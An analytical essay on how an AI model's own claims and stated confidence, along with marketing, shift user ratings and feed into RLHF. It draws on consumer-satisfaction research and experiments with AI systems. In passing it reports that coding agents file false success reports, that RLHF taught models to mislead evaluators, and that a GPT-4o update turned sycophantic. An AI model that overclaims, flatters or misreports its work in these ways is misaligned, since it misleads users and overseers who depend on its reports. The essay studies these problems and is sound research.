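# How an AI model's self-presentation and stated confidence affect user satisfaction ratings

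## What do user ratings record, and where do a model's own words enter them?

Companies that build AI models collect user feedback, meaning any signal of how much a person liked a response. They use it to compare models and train new ones, and they usually treat it as a measure of the quality of the model's work. Unlike most products, an AI model also talks about its own work. It can describe its abilities, promise a good result, express confidence and say that it has succeeded. This self-presentation may affect ratings independently of the work's quality. Research on whether it does comes from consumer psychology, experiments with AI systems and studies of how developers train models.

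Suppose two people ask a model for a cover letter and receive identical drafts. Before showing the draft, the model tells the first person "this will be excellent" and the second "this is a rough attempt". The first person gives the letter four stars out of five and the second gives it three, although nothing in the letter explains the difference. The ratings could also have been reversed, since a user who expects an excellent letter may be disappointed by a decent one and mark it down. Psychologists call a shift in ratings towards what someone expected assimilation, and a shift away from it contrast.

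*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case, except that the model did not describe itself. The experiment gave each of 162 participants one of six models, and first showed them a landing page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Before using the model, participants who saw the flattering page rated it higher than those who saw the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The ratings therefore depended partly on the description, whereas the quality of what participants produced depended only on which model they used. Most experiments in this field are also limited to descriptions that do not come from the model.

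### Who gives feedback, and when

Ordinary users can choose to give a thumbs up or thumbs down, but few do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. About 0.1% of messages received one. The hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a count of hearts mostly reflects those kinds of conversation. People also often used them to end a conversation warmly.

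According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation with each thumbs rating and may train models on it. The stored text includes anything the model wrote about itself in that conversation. Anthropic's coding tool also sometimes asks users "How is Claude doing this session?", but according to Anthropic's *Data usage*, this survey records only the rating, which the company cannot use for training. The survey asks users to judge a whole session, partly from memory.

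Most numerical scores come from people paid by researchers or developers. In PRISM, a public dataset from 2023, crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 100 just after reading them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. The scores correlated with length, formatting and refusal language at least as strongly as with text-based measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, such as factuality and creativity. Readers have to infer quality from cues, and a model's claim about its own quality is another such cue.

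Pairwise choices, in which someone picks the better of two answers, come from paid labellers, visitors to public comparison sites and occasionally ordinary users whose chatbot shows them two versions. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to "A" or "B" before training. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative.

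Behaviour is the only kind of feedback that every user gives, and they give it without being asked. The code editor company Cursor has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains this model on which suggestions people accept and reject. For its larger coding model, Cursor tracks whether an edit persists in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chatbots for which continuing the conversation within ten minutes of a response counts as a sign of satisfaction. Developers can also look for feedback in what users type next, such as a correction, a rephrased request or praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*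 (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) did this and found that complaints were common in later turns and praise was rare. Some of the praise went to models that had complied with requests they should have refused.

In all these cases, what a rating records depends a good deal on whether the rater can check the work. A user can see at once whether a limerick is funny, but can't tell what a summary leaves out of a contract they haven't read. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the usual obstacles, including haste, missing information and tasks that people judge badly even with unlimited time.

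Even with code, which either runs or fails, a user who hands over a long task may be rating the model's report of the work rather than the result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect longer background tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a complete outcome. But that feedback may not be clearer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who hand over long tasks rarely follow each step, so the model's own report often becomes their main account of what happened.

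### From a rating to a trained model

The standard way to improve a model using such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes roughly as follows.

1. Developers start with a model that already answers questions. They have it write several responses to each of many prompts and collect human judgements of those responses.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, on the judgements. It is usually a modified copy of the first. It takes in a response and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the responses that people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected.
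3. The original model then writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This step repeats many times.

In the third step, the reward model scores the new responses in place of the raters, so no person needs to read them. Any of the raters' habits that the reward model has learned therefore affect how it scores far more text than the raters saw.

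Meta's experiment with hearts shows how user ratings can change a model's wording. Han and colleagues assembled a million responses, most without a heart, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. They then trained the chatbot on that prediction, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and its tone had become more positive and bubbly. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which nobody had asked for. The reward model gave high scores to the kind of text that tends to receive hearts, so training produced more of it.

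Cursor turns user behaviour into rewards within hours and can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. Developers also use ratings to test models before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update in which both the training and the testing went wrong. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for a version of GPT-4o, and the small group of users who tried that version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it but began withdrawing it within days because it had become sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy. The test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the training.

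When raters cannot check the work, their approval may not reflect whether it is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after RLHF, human approval rose by 9.4% on a question-answering task and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted more wrong answers.

### Four places where a model's own words come in

A model can present itself at four points in a task, and the user has different things to go on at each.

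| Entry point | Example | What the user can go on at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description before the task | "I am good at contract law" | Earlier experience, if any |
| Promise about the result | "This draft will be excellent" | The request, but no draft |
| Confident wording inside the answer | "The deadline is certainly 30 June" | The answer itself |
| Report of success afterwards | "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" | The report, and the work if the user opens it |

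A model's description of itself is general, so it can affect how users read all of the model's later answers, but it may not be accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models describe their own character with how human raters see them. In a subset of nine models, the self-descriptions and human ratings were unrelated or negatively related on every trait except verbosity. The traits included boldness and deference but not competence, so the finding does not settle whether models misjudge their abilities.

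A promise, as in the cover letter example, concerns one piece of work, and the user can soon compare the result with it. An experimenter can delete a promise without changing the draft. Confident wording is harder to isolate because it is part of the answer itself, such as the word "certainly" or the choice of "is" over "may be", so removing it means rewriting the answer.

Reports of success are best documented for coding agents, AI models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. One agent reported that its fix ensured certain database tables would exist, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the agent's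 routine had discarded every instruction for creating the tables. Overclaims of this kind are easy to define because, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out, people can check them using only the agent's own record of what it did.

A maker's marketing and a model's reputation are separate from all four. Product pages, launch posts, leaderboard ranks and colleagues' recommendations also set expectations, and the landing pages in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues were marketing. A product page probably raises or lowers the ratings of all the model's responses together, and a reward model never receives it because it is outside the conversation. The model's own words vary from one response to the next and are part of the text that the reward model scores. If responses with a cheerful report of success get more thumbs up, the reward model can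 learn that pattern and training can strengthen it.

Meta's heart predictor took in up to ten turns of conversation along with the latest response, so its input often included an early promise. But the training in *CharacterFlywheel* changes only the last response in a fixed conversation, so that response may get credit for a reaction caused by a promise three turns earlier.

### When a rating counts as contaminated

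A rating is contaminated when it changes with the presentation while the quality of the work stays fixed. A systematic difference between ratings of the same work under two presentations is enough to show this, even if nobody knows the work's true score. Nobody can tell just by looking at the cover letter's ratings whether one user's four stars are too many or the other user's three are too few.

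On compar:IA, a French government website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or show a stored one all at once. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 texts that had appeared both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the wording was identical. The models made no claims about themselves, but the result shows how much an answer's presentation can affect its ratings. It also suggests that asking raters for their reasons won't reveal this effect, since these voters cited faults in the content.

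*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a test of how a model's own words affect its ratings, with AI judges in place of users. The judges scored code changes with no message, with the agent's real closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Replacing the unrelated message with the real one changed the rate at which judges accepted bad code by between −1.22 and +0.73 percentage points, depending on the judge, and none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. People may well react differently, but the experiment does not support the idea that a self-report always affects the judge's decision.

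The definition also depends on what counts as the work. Suppose a model answers a tax question and adds that it is sure of the deadline but unsure of the fee. The user then knows to look up the fee. The remark makes the answer more useful, so a higher rating reflects better quality and is not contamination. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people rely less on an AI's wrong suggestions.

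This holds only as far as the model is well calibrated, meaning that its expressed confidence matches how often it is right. If a model writes "certainly" on answers that are right 95 times in 100 and "my best guess" on answers that are right 60 times in 100, a user who cannot check the answers is right to value the first kind more. If the model writes "certainly" on everything, the word carries no information, and any effect it has on the rating is a distortion. Similarly, "all tests pass" is useful information if the tests ran and passed, but otherwise it is overclaiming. To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment therefore has to attach the same wording to both good and bad work. Everyday ratings do not separate the effect of wording from the quality of the work, and a user who has learned that a model's confidence is usually informative will probably keep rewarding it when it is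 not.

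## How do expectations change satisfaction with the same product?

Marketing researchers have asked since the 1960s whether raising a customer's expectations makes the customer more or less satisfied with the same product. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, imagines a craftsman whose customer asks on delivery whether the work is high quality. He can praise it or play it down, like the model with the cover letter. But the experiments and surveys mostly cover products such as pens, record players, clothing, restaurants and workplace software, and people's expectations came from sources such as researchers' messages, recommendations, advertising and earlier purchases. This evidence therefore concerns what others say about a product, and applies to self-presentation only by analogy.

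### Oliver's model

Most of this research relies on the expectation-disconfirmation model, which the marketing researcher Richard Oliver set out in 1977 and 1980. The model has four variables. Expectation is the quality a customer predicts before trying the product. Perceived performance is how good the product seems to the customer afterwards, which may differ from its actual quality. Disconfirmation is the gap between the two, positive when the product seems better than expected and negative when it seems worse. Satisfaction is the customer's overall reaction, which is roughly what a star rating measures.

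Oliver took the central idea of his model from adaptation level theory, the theory that people judge an experience by how far it is from the level they are used to. In his model, the expectation serves as that level. If a user expects a cover letter worth 7 out of 10 and receives one that seems worth 6, their satisfaction is the sum of two effects, a baseline set by the expectation of 7 and a reduction caused by the shortfall of 1.

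This gives the model four links. A higher expectation raises satisfaction directly, because the judgement starts from a higher point. It also makes disconfirmation more negative, because the same performance compares less favorably with it. Better perceived performance makes disconfirmation more positive, and more positive disconfirmation raises satisfaction.

Later researchers proposed that performance may also affect satisfaction directly, since a customer can enjoy a good product without comparing it with anything. They also proposed that expectation and perceived performance may be correlated, either because customers predict quality fairly well or because they tend to see what they expected to see.

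### Why a higher expectation pulls both ways

A claim that raises expectations therefore pushes satisfaction up through one link and down through another. If both have the same strength, they cancel exactly. Write E for expectation, P for perceived performance and S for satisfaction. If disconfirmation is P − E, and satisfaction is expectation plus disconfirmation, then

S = E + (P − E) = P

and the expectation has disappeared. Schiebler points out that a model of this kind predicts only that people like good products. For expectations to matter, one of the two effects has to be stronger than the other.

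Oliver argued that when a product differs from what customers expected, their surprise makes the difference look larger than it is. He proposed measuring disconfirmation by asking customers whether the product was better or worse than expected, and he treated their answers as independent of their initial expectations. He also advised sellers not to encourage high expectations, because customers would then be disappointed. Schiebler objects that this advice conflicts with the assumption of independence, because lowering expectations can prevent disappointment only if expectations affect disconfirmation.

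### Assimilation, contrast and a mixture of the two

Psychologists disagreed about which effect should be stronger. For example, a letter might deserve 6 out of 10 and get a 6 from a user who expected a 6, while two other users expected a 7 and a 10.

Assimilation theories predict that both of them will rate the letter above 6. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they learn conflicts with a choice they have made. Someone who is disappointed by a product they chose can ease the discomfort by deciding the product is not so bad. But as Schiebler notes, this explains only half of the predicted pattern. A buyer whose purchase turns out better than expected has no reason for discomfort, so dissonance does not explain why a low expectation would lower the rating.

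Deighton (1984) and Hoch and Ha (1986) offered another explanation, which covers both cases. They treated an expectation as a hypothesis that people test with a bias towards confirming it. A user who has heard that a letter is persuasive, or that it is weak, looks for sentences that fit that description and finds some. This bias should matter most when the product is hard to judge, because ambiguous evidence is easier to read as confirmation.

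Contrast theory predicts the reverse. Both hopeful users exaggerate the shortfall, so they rate the letter below 6, and the one who expected a 10 rates it lowest. A user who expected a 4 would be pleasantly surprised and rate it above 6.

Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, compared four theories, including assimilation-contrast theory, which combines these two. It predicts assimilation when the gap is small and contrast when it is large, so the user who expected a 7 rates the letter above 6 and the user who expected a 10 rates it below 6. Anderson also considered generalized negativity, in which people find a wrong prediction unpleasant and this lowers their rating of the product, so even the user who expected a 4 would rate the letter below 6.

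These theories imply different strategies for a seller or a model. Overclaiming raises satisfaction if assimilation is right, underselling raises it if contrast is right, a small exaggeration works best under assimilation-contrast theory, and accuracy works best under generalized negativity. Assimilation and contrast can also operate in the same person at once, in which case the person's rating shows only the net effect.

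### The early product experiments

In 1965 Cardozo published the first widely recognised experiment on this question. He varied what participants expected of a pen and how much effort they spent to obtain it. Among people who had made little effort, those with high expectations rated the pen lower than those with low expectations, which is a contrast effect. When people had made a considerable effort, those with high expectations rated it higher. Cardozo had predicted this reversal from cognitive dissonance, since people who have worked for something have more reason to convince themselves it was worth having. If the same holds for AI models, a user who has spent an hour refining a request may forgive a disappointing answer more readily than one who typed a single line.

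Four experiments over the following decade gave mixed results. Olshavsky and Miller (1972) varied the gap between what people expected and how the product actually performed, and found that people's ratings of its performance moved towards their expectations, an effect called assimilation. Anderson also found that ratings rose with expectations, but when expectations exceeded actual performance by too much, people rated the product less favourably than when the gap was somewhat smaller. The results of Cohen and Goldberg (1970) and Olson and Dover (1976) were not statistically significant.

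Anderson's result is the most useful of these because it could explain why the others disagree. If small gaps produce assimilation and large ones produce contrast, two careful experimenters could get opposite results by choosing gaps of different sizes. This is hard to check afterwards because there is no common scale for comparing an exaggerated description of a pen with one of another product.

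In the late 1970s most researchers stopped testing these theories against each other. They adopted Oliver's method of asking people about disconfirmation directly and studied how well the answers predicted satisfaction. In *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, Tse and Wilton (1988) varied the actual performance of a record player by distorting its sound. They found that perceived performance directly affected satisfaction, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation.

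The supplement to a 2025 meta-analysis, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, lists the correlations from this experiment, which had 62 participants. Satisfaction correlated at 0.81 with performance, 0.64 with disconfirmation and only 0.08 with expectation (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship). So people who thought the record player sounded good tended to be satisfied with it, and what they had expected made little difference. Schiebler criticises Tse and Wilton for interpreting the pattern afterwards without having stated any hypotheses in advance. That weakens their account of how people make the comparison more than it weakens the finding about performance, which many other studies also report.

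Other laboratory experiments in the supplement also show weak effects of expectation. Churchill and Surprenant (1982) found correlations of 0.09 and 0.18 between expectation and satisfaction in two studies with 126 and 180 participants. In four experiments on clothing by Chen-Yu and colleagues, these correlations were between 0.06 and 0.30, while performance correlated with satisfaction at above 0.7 in all four. A few experimenters found contrast, meaning that people who expected more were less satisfied. Ross and Kraft (1983) found correlations of −0.16 and −0.22 in two experiments on goods, with 160 people in each.

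### What the combined studies show

*Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025) combined 168 studies from 150 publications, with 184 separate samples and about 61,000 people in total. It estimated all the links in the model together. Each path estimate in the table below is for people who differ by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) on the first variable but have the same values on the other variables that feed into the second. It shows how many standard deviations apart they are on the second variable.

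| Link | Predicted direction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation to satisfaction | Positive under assimilation, negative under contrast | 0.11 |
| Expectation to disconfirmation | Negative | −0.01 |
| Performance to disconfirmation | Positive | 0.55 |
| Performance to satisfaction | Positive | 0.35 |
| Disconfirmation to satisfaction | Positive | 0.37 |
| Expectation with performance (a correlation) | Positive | 0.30 |

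The direct effect of expectation was positive, which supports assimilation, but it was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.18. If star ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an effect of this size is about a tenth of a star. Expectation had no detectable effect on disconfirmation, so the disappointment that should offset the direct effect did not appear, and the indirect effect through disconfirmation was also close to zero. The total effect of perceived performance, direct and indirect, was 0.55, about five times that of expectation.

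These estimates imply plain correlations with satisfaction of about 0.27 for expectation and 0.58 each for perceived performance and disconfirmation. The correlation for expectation is more than twice the direct effect, mainly because people who expected more also thought the product performed better. They may have been right, since good products get good reputations, in which case their higher ratings are not biased. Or their expectations may have changed how the product seemed to them. Surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the direct effect may underestimate assimilation and the plain correlation may overestimate it.

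Experiments are a better guide, because researchers can give people high or low expectations regardless of how good the product is. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, in Schiebler's dissertation, reports a correlation between expectation and satisfaction of 0.40 in surveys that asked about both afterwards, 0.27 in studies that recorded expectations beforehand, and 0.18 in the 26 experiments. The surveys probably exaggerate the effect, since satisfied customers may remember having expected more than they did. A correlation of 0.18 means that expectations account for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. Even this figure doesn't isolate the effect of a claim about the product, because Schiebler also counted studies as experiments if the researchers had varied only the product's performance.

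The correlation also varies widely across situations. A rough calculation from the between-study variation reported in the supplement puts most of the underlying correlations between −0.14 and 0.68, so contrast may occur in some settings even though the average effect is assimilation.

The variation seems to depend partly on how easily people can judge the product. In the dissertation, the correlation between expectation and satisfaction was 0.33 for services, which researchers generally consider harder to evaluate, and 0.23 for products. Experiments by Yi (1993) and Nyer (1996) found stronger assimilation when the experience was ambiguous. Oliver's extreme example was hand sanitizer, which customers can judge only by their expectations because they cannot observe how well it works.

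At the opposite extreme, Schiebler's own experiment found that expectations had no detectable effect on satisfaction (a correlation of 0.02). The experiment had 269 participants, varied both the expectations and the performance of a drugstore product, and presented the performance as a definite number. Schiebler suggests that the number may have left people no room to interpret what they had received. This is one experiment, and he acknowledges that it may have missed a real effect. But if his explanation is right, praising an AI model should raise satisfaction more with its summary of a contract the user hasn't read than with its limerick, which the user can judge directly.

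The link between expectations and satisfaction may also depend on whether people are predicting what will happen or judging what should happen. The correlation with satisfaction was 0.29 for predictions and 0.15 for judgments of what should happen, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Advertising and self-description mainly change predictions, while a promise can also create an obligation.

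The averages give little information about the effect of the gap's size, which was the issue Anderson raised. The usual analysis fits a straight line, which can come out nearly flat and hide a real effect if expectations raise ratings up to a point and lower them beyond it. Schiebler found five studies that allowed for curves, four of them on workplace software. Brown, Venkatesh and Goyal reported assimilation-contrast in 2011 and again in 2014, each time in a study that followed 1,113 users. The 2011 paper also found that falling short of expectations had a larger effect than exceeding them. Venkatesh and Goyal (2010), with 1,143 users, found generalized negativity instead. The remaining two studies, including Schiebler's own, found only an effect of performance. Researchers who looked for a limit to assimilation often found one, but their results differed on what happens to people who expected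 too little.

### Is disconfirmation different from satisfaction?

In the meta-analysis, disconfirmation predicts satisfaction well, but expectation does not predict disconfirmation. This is odd because disconfirmation is supposed to be performance minus expectation, so a higher expectation should lower it when performance is fixed. One explanation is that people who say a product was "better than expected" often mean only that they liked it.

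Careless wording does not explain much of the overlap between disconfirmation and satisfaction, though some questions are carelessly worded. Oliver and Burke (1999) asked restaurant customers to compare each part of the restaurant with their expectations, rating the maître d', for example, from "much worse" to "much better". But a 2018 study of airlines measured disconfirmation partly by agreement with "I was treated like royalty", which does not mention expectations. Schiebler and colleagues could classify the questions in 111 of the 125 studies that asked people directly. In 58 the scale covered the whole range from worse to better than expected, and in 53 at least one question covered only part of it. The correlation with satisfaction was 0.59 in the first group and 0.64 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

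In the dissertation's version of the data, the average correlation between disconfirmation and satisfaction was 0.60. It was at least 0.70 in 29 studies and at least 0.80 in 11. Two measures of the same thing usually correlate that strongly. Schiebler's check for unpublished results suggested that very strong correlations were missing, whereas weak ones usually are. He speculates that some researchers measured both disconfirmation and satisfaction, could not distinguish the two, and left disconfirmation out of their reports.

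Brill, Munoz and Miller (2019) surveyed 244 users of digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The supplement lists correlations of 0.83 between expectation and satisfaction, 0.84 between disconfirmation and satisfaction, and 0.83 between expectation and disconfirmation. If disconfirmation measured a real gap between expectations and experience, the last correlation would mean that users with the highest expectations tended to be the ones whose assistants most exceeded them. It seems more likely that people who liked their assistant gave favourable answers to every question. Because the survey asked about everything at one time, it is weak evidence on whether raising expectations makes people like an assistant more.

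Customers who answer after using a product also have to rely on their memory of what they expected, which the experience may have changed. Someone who is pleased with a letter may forget having hoped for more. Researchers can avoid this by recording the expectation beforehand and subtracting it from perceived performance. In the dissertation, the gap calculated this way had a correlation of 0.48 with satisfaction, compared with 0.60 when people judged the gap themselves. But subtracting the expectation tends to make the gap negatively related to expectation by arithmetic alone.

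Disconfirmation may still be a meaningful concept. Oliver (1980) and Churchill and Surprenant (1982) found that it predicted satisfaction even after accounting for perceived performance, and the 0.37 in the table is an estimate of the same kind. But the result would be the same if the measure of disconfirmation were just a second measure of satisfaction. Experiments like Anderson's, in which the researcher raised expectations and ratings fell, are more convincing evidence for disappointment.

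### When does a claim pay? A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not come from data. A cover letter has a true quality P of 6 out of 10, and the user expects a quality of E. Satisfaction is

S = P + 0.3(E − P) + 0.2(P − E)

The term with 0.3 represents assimilation, and the term with 0.2 represents contrast. When E exceeds P by more than 2, the gap is too obvious to overlook, so the assimilation term no longer applies.

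| Expectation | Assimilation | Contrast | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 6.1 |
| 8 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | none | −0.8 | 5.2 |

Up to the cut-off, a claim that raises expectations also raises satisfaction if the assimilation coefficient is larger than the contrast coefficient. Here each extra point of expectation adds 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to satisfaction. If the two coefficients were swapped, each point would lower satisfaction by 0.1. If they were equal, claims would make no difference, as in the sum where expectation cancelled out. Past the cut-off, only the contrast coefficient applies, and each further point lowers satisfaction by 0.2. Crossing the cut-off also lowers satisfaction immediately, from 6.2 to about 5.6.

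Below the cut-off, a one-point increase in actual quality raises satisfaction by 0.9, nine times as much as a one-point increase in expectations.

The example also shows why small exaggerations reveal little about the psychology. For expectations of 6, 7 and 8, coefficients of 0.8 and 0.7 would give the same ratings as 0.3 and 0.2, because only the difference between the coefficients matters in that range. An experimenter would need to include a large gap to tell the two cases apart. For the same reason, when an experiment finds no effect of expectations, two strong effects may be cancelling out.

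The effect of a claim also depends on how much the user believes it. Suppose the user would otherwise expect a 6 and the model describes the letter as a 10. A user who believes this completely expects a 10 and ends up with a satisfaction score of 5.2. A user who half believes it expects an 8 and ends up with 6.2. Some scepticism can therefore leave the user more satisfied after an extravagant claim, at least the first time. Economists' two-period models of advertised quality also cover what happens when the customer comes back.

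Schiebler advises marketers to exaggerate modestly, because assimilation seems to be the stronger effect and is most likely when the gap is small. That advice is harder to follow for someone who doesn't know how good the work is. If the letter is equally likely to deserve a 5 or a 6, an accurate expectation of 5.5 produces an average satisfaction of 5.5. An expectation of 7 raises the average to 5.65. An expectation of 8, which was the best choice when the letter was certain to be a 6, lowers it to 5.3, because the gap is too wide half the time.

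## Does describing an AI system as more capable raise its ratings?

Experiments on AI systems have had conflicting results. In the landing-page experiment, Morabito and colleagues concluded that flattering descriptions raised ratings. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who expected less rated the same service higher. In all the experiments in this section, the claims about a system came from researchers, reviewers or an interface's designers, and never from the system itself.

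### What the landing pages changed

Each landing page gave a model's name, release year, knowledge cutoff and scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with others from the same family. Morabito and colleagues used a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, GPT and Claude. They paired every model with every page from its family and assigned nine people to each pairing, so someone who saw the page for GPT-5 might really be using GPT-3.5.

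Participants then worked with the model on three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best entry for each task won $10. Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness, ease of use, and intelligence. The researchers combined the first two ratings into one score. The average ratings before the session were as follows.

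| Landing page | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Ratings differed significantly between the flattering and unflattering pages on both scales, by 0.43 and 0.66 standard deviations. But a company deciding whether to exaggerate would compare the flattering page with the accurate one, and those ratings differed by only 0.16 and 0.13 points. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect was that the unflattering page lowered perceived intelligence by about half a point compared with the accurate page.

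These averages probably understate the pages' effect, because a third of the oversold group and a third of the undersold group saw the page for a middling model. Comparing everyone who saw a strong model's page with everyone who saw a weak model's page would probably show a larger difference. The researchers also found no sign that frequent chatbot users were harder to influence, although 162 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

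According to the paper, participants filled in the first survey before they saw the landing page. If so, the page could not have affected their answers. But a gap in perceived intelligence this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0009), so the paper probably lists the steps in the wrong order. If the order is correct, the groups differed by chance from the start, and the gap would tend to shrink on a second measurement anyway.

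### Did the description still matter after use?

After the three tasks, ratings had fallen among people who saw a flattering page, fallen slightly among those who saw an accurate one, and risen among those who saw an unflattering one. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. However, they report how much each group's ratings changed but not the average ratings after use, and the direction of the changes is not enough to confirm their conclusion. The table below starts from the real averages for intelligence and adds three invented sets of changes.

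| Change in oversold group | Change in undersold group | Final ratings | Remaining effect of the flattering page |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | +0.20 | 5.26 and 4.99 | +0.27, assimilation |
| −0.33 | +0.34 | 5.13 and 5.13 | None |
| −0.50 | +0.50 | 4.96 and 5.29 | −0.33, contrast |

In every row, one group's ratings fall and the other's rise. The researchers' wording is also unclear. They write in the abstract that oversold users rated the model more favourably, but in their list of findings they write that these users rated models "more favorably before use and less favorably after". That could mean less favourably than before, or less favourably than the undersold group.

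The two groups also used different models. The strongest model in a family can't be oversold by showing a better one's page, so two-thirds of the oversold group used a weak model and none used a strong one. In the undersold group, two-thirds used a strong model and none used a weak one. Ratings could therefore have fallen in the oversold group and risen in the undersold group just because weak models disappoint people and strong ones impress them. But if oversold users did give higher ratings at the end, they were rating worse models, which would make the description's lasting effect more impressive. Only the middling models appear in both groups, with 18 people in each.

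One analysis does adjust for the model's real strength. Among people using equally strong models, ratings rose more the further the page had undersold the model, and fell more the further it had oversold it. So the description's effect shrank with use, but this analysis doesn't show how much of it remained.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that evaluations reflect expectations more than performance. The experiment is well suited to testing this because the researchers paired pages and models evenly. They could compare the final ratings of the 54 people who saw a strong model's page with those of the 54 who saw a weak model's page, and then compare the ratings of the 54 who used a strong model with those of the 54 who used a weak one. The title would be right if the first difference were larger, but the paper reports neither difference.

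Even a lasting gap would not necessarily mean that people had misjudged their experience. Someone told by the page that they are using GPT-5 may have already heard a lot about it, and three short tasks are little evidence against a strong reputation. They may reasonably keep rating the model as intelligent after a poor session. This applies less to a thumbs up on a single answer, which is supposed to record whether that answer was good.

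### What changed people's minds?

Morabito and colleagues examined what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The estimates below show how many standard deviations higher or lower that change was for each one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease of use | Change in intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
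| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence about doing the task with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The estimates for quality are not distinguishable from zero, and the other four are all significant at p < 0.001.

The weak result for quality gives the title some support, even though it concerns changes in ratings and not final ratings. A user who expects good work and gets it has no reason to change their mind. But in this experiment the pages were unrelated to the models' real strength, so people with good models did not start out with higher opinions on average. If quality had strongly affected the final ratings, it should therefore have affected the changes too, unless people who were enthusiastic about chatbots from the start also produced better work.

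How much support this provides depends on how well the researchers measured quality. GPT-5 scored the submissions, and three people scored a sample of them. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the average human score was 0.58 for pictures, 0.17 for job messages and 0.16 for acronyms. The human raters did not agree much with each other either, with average correlations of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.23 respectively. Scores this noisy will correlate weakly with almost anything, including what users thought.

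The models also produced fairly similar work. Model strength accounted for about 7% of the variation in overall scores, after allowing for the description, and had no detectable effect on the pictures. Users could hardly reward such small differences in quality.

The two successful predictors are themselves close to ratings. After each task, participants chose whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. As in the consumer surveys, this may be little more than a second measure of satisfaction. For the confidence measure, participants were asked before each task whether they would succeed with the chatbot, and afterwards whether they had ("I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot"). The researchers treat this as a measure of people's belief in their own ability, independent of their view of the model. It could equally reflect how good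 the result seemed compared with what they had predicted. If so, the finding matches the consumer research on perceived performance.

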